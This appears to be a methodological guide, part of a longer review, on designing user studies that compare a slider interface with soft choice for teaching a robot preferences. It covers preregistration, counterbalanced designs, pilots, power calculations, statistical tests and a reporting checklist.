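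Kharyal and colleagues also report that R4 matches or beats three methods that learn from choices, but they tested this only with simulated users. Their human participants gave only ratings, so the study can't show whether people would teach a robot better with ratings than with choices.

A method that performs best in simulation may not appeal to people, even when the form of answer stays the same. This happened with information gain in *Improving through Interaction*.

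The choice of tasks is also biased, because researchers can compare people with a simulated user only on tasks for which somebody has already written a reward function to generate the simulated answers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Foresight*, point out that simulated teachers are unavailable for unsolved real-world problems. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 answers of their own because it was unclear how to write a suitable reward. Preferences about serving a drink are probably closer to the backflip than to a standard walking task, since nobody can write a formula in advance for what a particular customer wants.

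Researchers have also tested few people. Liu and colleagues compared human and simulated teachers in a study of 18 users, with different people in each condition. With two groups of nine, such a study would reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of research from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed methods for learning from preferences were tested with people other than their authors.

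Simulation is therefore reasonable for comparing methods of picking pairs or interpreting slider answers, provided that tests with people later confirm the result. It is a poor way to decide whether to use a slider at all, or to estimate how many answers a slider would save. At a similar noise level, Wilde and colleagues' simulations underestimated how much better the slider would predict people's answers than soft choice would, but in another task a simulation could just as easily overestimate the slider's advantage.

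## How should a user study of a slider interface be designed?

Researchers can't use simulation to settle whether to give people a slider or a choice between options, so they need a study with participants. The drink-serving studies by Wilde and colleagues are a good starting point because they show roughly how large the effects might be and what a new study should do differently.

### Decide what should get better

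A slider could help the robot learn more, lead to better behaviour or make teaching more pleasant. Testing each of these claims requires a different study design, so researchers should pick one as the main claim and treat the others as secondary.

| Main claim | Main measure | What the study needs |
|---|---|---|
| The robot learns more | Prediction of answers kept out of learning | A robot that learns from each participant's own answers |
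| The robot behaves better | A direct choice between the two learned trajectories | Many participants, and a task with room for improvement |
| Teaching is a better experience | Ease, mental demand and time | Realistic queries, even if the robot doesn't learn from the answers |

The claim about experience is the easiest to test. *BlenDAgger* (2026) compares two ways of correcting a robot arm. Between rounds, the researchers trained the robot on an expert's corrections instead of the participants', which saved time and kept the robot the same for everyone. They could still compare how people experienced the two methods, but not how much the robot would have learned from the participants' own corrections over several rounds.

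Success on one claim doesn't guarantee success on another. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had 449 people choose between films. One group of 151 also confirmed or removed the software's statements about their taste. This did not help the software predict their other choices, but they clearly preferred the summary of their taste that used these corrections.

Researchers who measure several things and choose their main claim afterwards tend to pick a result that came out well by luck. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes a large psychology project in which 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeat studies did, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large. *Crisis Ahead?* (2022) warns that studies of people and robots may have similar problems.

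The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, measures, statistical tests and rules for excluding participants before collecting data. They can still look for unexpected patterns later, as long as they label them exploratory. Wojtowicz and colleagues preregistered both of their experiments.

### Cross the answer format with the choice of queries

A study should combine both answer formats with both ways of picking pairs, which gives four conditions. Wilde and colleagues covered all four, but only by spreading them over two groups of people. Their ratings of the final trajectory show why that is a problem:

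| How the robot picked pairs | Slider | Soft choice | Slider's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (first study) | 3.6 | 3.9 | −0.3 |
| Information gain (second study) | 4.5 | 4.2 | +0.3 |

The two rows come from different groups of people, who may have rated differently. That could explain why the slider seems to help only when the robot picks its queries well. Both groups used the slider with information gain, and their ratings for that condition also differ by 0.3 (4.2 and 4.5).

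If everyone completes all four conditions, the slider's average lead across the two ways of picking pairs measures how much it helps overall. The difference between the two leads, called the interaction, measures how much the slider's benefit depends on how the robot picks pairs. If the four ratings are equally variable and equally correlated, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average lead of the same size.

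Even this design doesn't fully isolate the effect of the answer format. When the robot picks pairs by information gain, it uses a different formula for each format, so slider users and soft choice users see different pairs. The study therefore tests each format together with the questions that suit it, which is reasonable for a finished product. To test the format alone, researchers can prepare two lists of random pairs and alternate which list goes with which format.

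Researchers can also test how much it helps to know how far a participant moved the slider, without asking more questions. They train one model on the full slider answers and another on only which side of the bar the participant chose. Both models learn from the same answers, so any difference in their predictions comes from how the software uses the distance. This doesn't replace a comparison with real button choices, because people might choose differently with buttons.

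### Should everyone use both formats?

If each participant uses both formats, researchers can compare each person's results across the two, so differences in how generously or consistently people rate add less noise. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) gives this reduction in noise as a reason for measuring the same people repeatedly. To detect the 0.3-point difference in ratings from the second slider study, researchers would need about 90 people if everyone used both formats, but about 320 in total if they split people into two groups that each used one.

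The drawback of having each participant use both formats is that the first can affect her responses to the second. By her second set of queries, she has seen more trajectories, knows better what she wants and may be tired. She may also find three buttons restrictive if she has just used the slider. Having a separate group use each format avoids these effects and keeps sessions short, so it makes sense if a pilot shows that order matters a lot.

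Researchers can spread order effects evenly by balancing the order of the conditions. With conditions A, B, C and D, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put every condition in each position once and directly after each of the others once. The number of participants should then be a multiple of four. Wilde and colleagues randomised the order, which avoids bias on average but can leave a small study unbalanced. If each of 14 people starts with one of two formats at random, there is an 18% chance that at least ten start with the same one.

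A study can also mix the two approaches. In *BlenDAgger*, each participant used both correction methods but did only one of two tasks. A slider study could do the same, giving each participant either the drink task or a more complex one, where soft choice might leave the robot more to learn.

### Prepare people without telling them what to want

Wilde and colleagues gave participants instructions and a two-question quiz. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) did more to prepare the 16 people who taught simulated robots to swing up and balance a pole. A researcher went through the instructions with each participant, showed them clips of success and failure, answered questions and let them practise with the interface.

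Their instructions also advised people on which clip to prefer, such as the one in which the pole swings higher. Such advice makes sense when everyone has the same goal, but in the drink task it would replace the customer's preference with the researchers'. The five-factor form in the slider study has a milder version of this problem. A new study could instead end with an open question about what mattered, which might also reveal features that the robot lacks. However, people may answer less consistently without the form.

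Researchers can't mark a customer's own slider answers as right or wrong, so for practice they can give her a temporary goal, such as "only speed matters", and tell her whether she moved the marker towards the faster motion. They can also show her several very different trajectories before the first query to give her some idea of how much the motions can vary. This makes her more like the simulated user, which has access to the whole range in advance. If customers in a café wouldn't get such a preview, the slider may work better in the study than it would there.

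The two formats should differ only in the answer control, with the same video player, replay button and waiting time. In *SkillComposer* (2026), a study of programming robots in everyday language, 12 people likewise used two systems through an identical interface.

People also need a reason to answer carefully. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), researchers told 60 participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded. The robot actually followed a script, and everyone received the maximum payment. The researchers explained the deception afterwards. A slider study doesn't need to deceive anyone, because the robot can learn from the answers and show the customer the result.

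### Spend the queries carefully

A study with four conditions can easily become too long. This plan keeps the ten learning queries per condition that Wilde and colleagues used:

| Purpose | Queries |
|---|---|
| Learning, ten in each of the four conditions | 40 |
| Validation with the slider | 10 |
| Validation with soft choice | 10 |
| Repeated queries, five in each format | 10 |
| Total | 70 |

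If each clip lasts nine seconds, each choice takes two seconds and each slider answer takes five seconds, the queries take about 25 minutes. Instructions, practice, ratings and breaks could bring the session to 45 minutes or an hour. For comparison, participants in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* judged 75 pairs in sessions of about an hour.

Fewer learning queries might make a difference in behaviour easier to see. For the driving simulation, the appendix gives relative rewards of .92 for the slider and .89 for soft choice after five information-gain queries, and .98 and .95 after ten. Neither interface has much room to improve after ten queries.

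Researchers can also retrain the model after every answer and plot how well it predicts the remaining answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this with their participants' 20 choices. Participants' feedback on statements about their taste helped most when the software had few choices to learn from, and helped less as choices accumulated. A score taken only at the end would not have shown this. For a slider, such a curve would show how many soft choices one slider answer is worth, without taking any more of participants' time.

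Researchers should include pairs with the same drink in the validation queries and spread these queries over the session in case people's answers drift. Repeated queries should swap the left and right options. Researchers should score slider answers and soft choices separately, which the mixed test in the slider study did not do.

### Choose the bar and the display

People may leave the marker too close to where it starts, so its starting position is part of the design. Researchers have several options:

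- Starting in the middle favours neither side. But the interface should require a click, or a skipped query will look like a tie.
- Starting at a random position lets researchers measure how strongly the start affects the answer. It also adds noise. If people move the marker only 80% of the way to where it belongs, random starts along the whole bar add an error with a standard deviation of about 0.12.
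- Hiding the marker until the customer clicks on the bar removes the starting position altogether.

A random starting position is therefore useful in a pilot, and a hidden marker is probably the safest choice for the main study. Either way, a separate "can't tell" button would distinguish uncertainty from a real tie.

Video lets people replay the motions, and it makes recruiting 90 participants much easier because they can take part remotely. A physical robot lets them hear the motor and feel how close the arm comes, but 70 queries require 140 motions. If each motion lasts nine seconds and the robot needs 20 seconds to reset after it, the motions and resets alone take about 68 minutes.

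A good compromise is to show the queries on video and run the final trajectories on the robot. People may judge the same motion differently in the two settings, so a poor final rating could mean that the robot learned badly or that the video was misleading. Researchers could check by also showing the final trajectories on video.

The study design should also specify whether participants can replay the motions. Wilde and colleagues let participants restart both videos, while the viewpoint study allowed no repeats and kept the answer buttons inactive until both motions had finished. Replays help people who miss something, and inactive buttons prevent hasty answers, so a slider study could use both.

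### Use a pilot to make a prediction

The pilot by Wilde and colleagues produced a single noise level from three people. A pilot with about ten people, who then stay out of the main study, could support a much better simulated user.

Researchers would first estimate the noise in two ways. They would repeat slider queries and divide the standard deviation of the differences between first and second answers by √2. They would also fit the whole formula, as Wilde and colleagues did. Only the second estimate includes errors in the formula itself.

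Suppose repeated answers differ by a standard deviation of 0.28, which implies a noise level of 0.2, but the formula fits best with a noise level of 0.35. If the two sources of error are independent, the formula contributes an error of √(0.35² − 0.2²), or about 0.29. A simulated user can reproduce both by drawing one error of size 0.29 for each pair, reusing it whenever that pair appears again, and adding a fresh error of size 0.2 to every answer. This is still optimistic, because real errors in the formula probably affect similar pairs in similar ways and won't cancel out over many queries.

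Soft choice needs its own noise level, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show a careful way to choose such settings. They divided participants into five groups, chose the settings that worked best for four groups and tested them on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested on every group. They found that some settings they had fixed before the experiment limited the method's performance, and they recommend a small pilot for each new subject.

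Next, researchers simulate the whole study, say 1,000 times, with the planned number of participants, queries and measures. They draw each simulated user's noise and saturation from the range found in the pilot. If the slider's lead in log-likelihood falls between 1 and 7 in 95% of these runs, they publish that range as their prediction before the main study starts.

They should also predict simpler quantities, such as how often people answer "about equal" and push the marker to the end, because a prediction of the overall lead can be correct only because two errors cancel out, and if it is wrong, it doesn't show what went wrong. In the 2021 study, for example, a prediction about the "about equal" button could have shown whether the formula for soft choice caused its unexpectedly poor score with people.

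If the result falls outside the predicted range, researchers can correct the formula and test it on new people. A good match to the original participants would prove little if the formula had been refitted to their data. If the result falls within the range, the simulated user becomes more credible for similar questions, such as which pairs to show, but not necessarily for other tasks.

### Work out how many people to recruit

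Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. For a paired comparison, what matters is the standardised difference d, which is the average of the per-person differences divided by their standard deviation. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, the number of people needed is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² + 2

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 2 is a small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the same data.

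| Participants | Smallest standardised difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 14 | about 0.8 |
| 18 | about 0.7 |
| 34 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0.3 |

In the second slider study, 14 people rated the final trajectory 4.5 ± 0.2 with the slider and 4.2 ± 0.3 with soft choice. Multiplying these standard errors by √14 gives standard deviations of about 0.75 and 1.12. The paper doesn't report how strongly a person's two ratings were correlated. If the correlation was 0.5, the standard deviation of the differences is:

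√(0.75² + 1.12² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 1.12) ≈ 0.99

The standardised difference is therefore 0.3 / 0.99, or about 0.3, and a study would need about 90 people to detect it reliably. With 14 people, the chance of detecting it was only about 18%. The estimate of 90 is rough, since it would rise to about 160 if the correlation were 0 and fall to about 45 if it were 0.8. The paper also rounds its standard errors to one decimal place, so even with a correlation of exactly 0.5, the number needed could be anywhere from about 60 to 120.

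The slider's lead in predicting answers was much larger, with a standardised difference of about 1.7 under the same assumed correlation. Six people would be enough to detect it. Researchers should therefore choose their main claim before they recruit anyone, because the number of people they need depends on it.

Basing the sample size on an earlier result is risky, because small studies often overestimate effects. If the true difference in ratings were half the earlier estimate, the study would need about 350 people. It is better to base the sample size on the smallest difference that would matter in practice. A café owner might not care about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but might replace an interface for half a point. With the same standard deviation, detecting a half-point difference would take 34 people.

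Recent robot studies show how much depends on the assumptions:

- *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026), which is about a robot guide dog, calculated that 12 people would be enough to detect a large effect. The researchers recruited 15 because they planned to use tests based on ranks, which can be less sensitive.
- *A Robot-Led Intervention for Emotion Regulation* (2025) needed only 21 people for a medium effect, with five measurements per person and a correlation of 0.5.
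- The study of trust in robots mentioned above made similar assumptions but planned for 30, to allow for dropouts and for errors in those assumptions.

A slider study that takes two measurements per person needs 34 people to detect a medium effect, rather than the 21 needed with five measurements per person.

In *Have I Got the Power?*, Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues observe that most papers at recent human-robot interaction conferences reported no power analysis. Researchers who can recruit only a fixed number of people can still do what the statistics guide *Reporting Power Analyses* calls a sensitivity analysis. They calculate the smallest effect their study could detect, as in the table above, and report it with the results.

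### Match the test to the data

| Data | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| One score per person for each of two formats, such as log-likelihood | Paired t-test |
| Each person's ratings of two formats | Wilcoxon signed-rank test |
| Each person's ratings or rankings of three or more versions | Friedman test, then pairwise comparisons |
| Many answers per person, or formats crossed with query selection | Mixed model |

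A paired t-test evaluates whether the average per-person difference is further from zero than chance would explain. It works well if the differences are roughly normally distributed or there are many participants, but a few extreme scores can distort the result of a small study. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size and checks whether the larger ones favour one format. It suits ratings, where the step from 3 to 4 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. Its standard version drops everyone who gave both formats the same rating, so a study with many ties loses power.

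The Friedman test ranks the versions for each person and checks whether their average ranks differ. The viewpoint study used it to compare three displays, then compared them in pairs with Wilcoxon tests. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026), which compares language models, calculated that a Friedman test with four versions needs about 37 people to detect weak agreement in how they rank the versions. The test can show that the four conditions of a slider study differ, but it can't separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the queries.

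A mixed model can separate them:

score = average + slider effect + query effect + interaction + order effect + person effect + error

The person effect gives each participant a separate average, but the model should also let the slider's effect vary from person to person. Otherwise it will treat 200 answers from ten people almost like answers from 200 people and greatly understate the uncertainty in the slider's effect. Several tests in the delivery game experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had this problem.

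Testing several hypotheses also makes false alarms more likely. With six independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, there is a 26% chance that at least one result is significant. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for every test to 5% divided by the number of tests. The Holm correction protects equally well against false alarms and is at least as powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is above its threshold. With p-values of .012, .02 and .04, only the first is significant under Bonferroni (the threshold is .017), but all three are significant under Holm.

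Wilde and colleagues do not mention correcting for testing six hypotheses. The slider's lead in prediction (p < .001) would still be significant after a correction, but their finding that people preferred the final trajectories from information gain (p ≈ .05) would not. A correction also increases the number of participants needed: detecting a standardised difference of 0.3 takes about 120 people at a significance threshold of 1.7%, instead of 90 at 5%.

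### Don't mistake "not significant" for "equal"

A non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.3-point difference in ratings, again assuming a correlation of 0.5, runs from about −0.3 to 0.9. The slider's final trajectories might have been anywhere from slightly worse to almost a full point better.

Researchers need an equivalence test to support a claim of equality. They first choose a range of differences too small to matter, such as half a point in either direction, and then check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside it. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

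Wilde and colleagues report partial support for the prediction that people would find the slider as expressive as soft choice, because the differences were not significant. In the second study, both formats scored 4.3. If the correlation between people's ratings of the two formats is 0.5, the interval for the difference (slider minus soft choice) is about −0.35 to 0.35, which supports equality to within half a point. In the first study, the interval is about −0.8 to 0.2, so the slider could have been clearly less expressive. An equivalence test with a half-point margin needs about 36 people if the formats are equal and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.

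Muslimani and Taylor draw too strong a conclusion from small groups. They found no significant differences by gender, age, education or background in computer science, and they take this as a sign that their method works for diverse users. But only 12 people took part in the cart-and-pole task. The women's average score for learning was 26% lower than the men's, with a p-value of .085, which is too weak to establish a difference but doesn't rule one out. The study of language models is more careful. After 100 people showed no strong, consistent preference among the methods, the paper concludes that any differences are probably subtle.

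### Recruit people who resemble future users

Muslimani and Taylor also surveyed 45 papers on preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half tested their algorithms on people other than the authors. Of the papers that did, only 41% included non-experts, and none gave enough detail about its participants, such as their gender, ethnicity and education.

The survey excluded work on language models, purely theoretical papers, and preprints posted only on one online archive. Its table lists 22 papers with outside participants and 23 without. One paper appears in both lists, so the share with outside participants could be exactly half.

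The studies in the table are also small. Among the 18 papers with a known number of participants, the median is 19, which is enough to detect a standardised difference of about 0.7 in a paired test. Only one paper had more than 90 participants.

Muslimani and Taylor's own study reports age, gender, ethnicity, education and field of expertise. Its sample still wasn't typical, since 12 of the 16 participants had a background in AI or machine learning. Wilde and colleagues report age and gender but not experience with robots. An engineer who knows what a weighted sum is may well use a slider differently from a café customer.

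The user study design guide *gaining power (1)* explains that similar participants produce less noise, which makes an effect easier to detect but limits the conclusion to people like them. *BlenDAgger* restricted its analysis to non-experts and excluded one participant with a lot of robotics experience. For a café robot, researchers could likewise recruit only people who have never programmed a robot, but include a range of ages and education levels. Adding more participants of the same kind would make the result more precise but wouldn't show whether it applies to anyone else.

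### Reporting checklist

Space limits often keep important details out of papers on human-robot interaction. Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues (2023) propose putting them in an appendix with a standard format. For a slider study, the appendix should cover the following:

| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The main hypothesis, secondary hypotheses and preregistration, with any later changes |
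| Participants | Recruitment, payment, age, gender, ethnicity, education, and experience with robots and machine learning |
| Exclusions | How many people started, finished and were excluded, with reasons |
| Sample size | The smallest difference of interest, desired power and assumed correlation |
| Design | Which conditions each person completed, and how many people had each order |
| Preparation | Full instructions, quiz, practice, examples, and any list of factors shown to participants |
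| Robot | The trajectories, their features and the method of picking pairs |
| Answer controls | Labels, step size, the marker's start, whether a click is required, and any "can't tell" button |
| Display | Video or physical robot, viewpoint, clip length and replay rules |
| Queries | The number for learning, validation and repetition, and when each type appeared |
| Model | The formula and noise level for each format, how researchers chose them, and the base of any logarithm |
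| Answers | The distribution of slider positions, the share of "about equal" answers, agreement on repeated queries, and answer times |
| Learning | Results for each validation format, including how often the model predicted the preferred trajectory |
| Behaviour | Ratings of the final trajectories, and how often both formats led to the same one |
| Statistics | Tests, effect sizes, confidence intervals, corrections and equivalence margins |
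| Simulation | The prediction made before the study, next to the result |
| Materials | Code, videos and anonymised answers |
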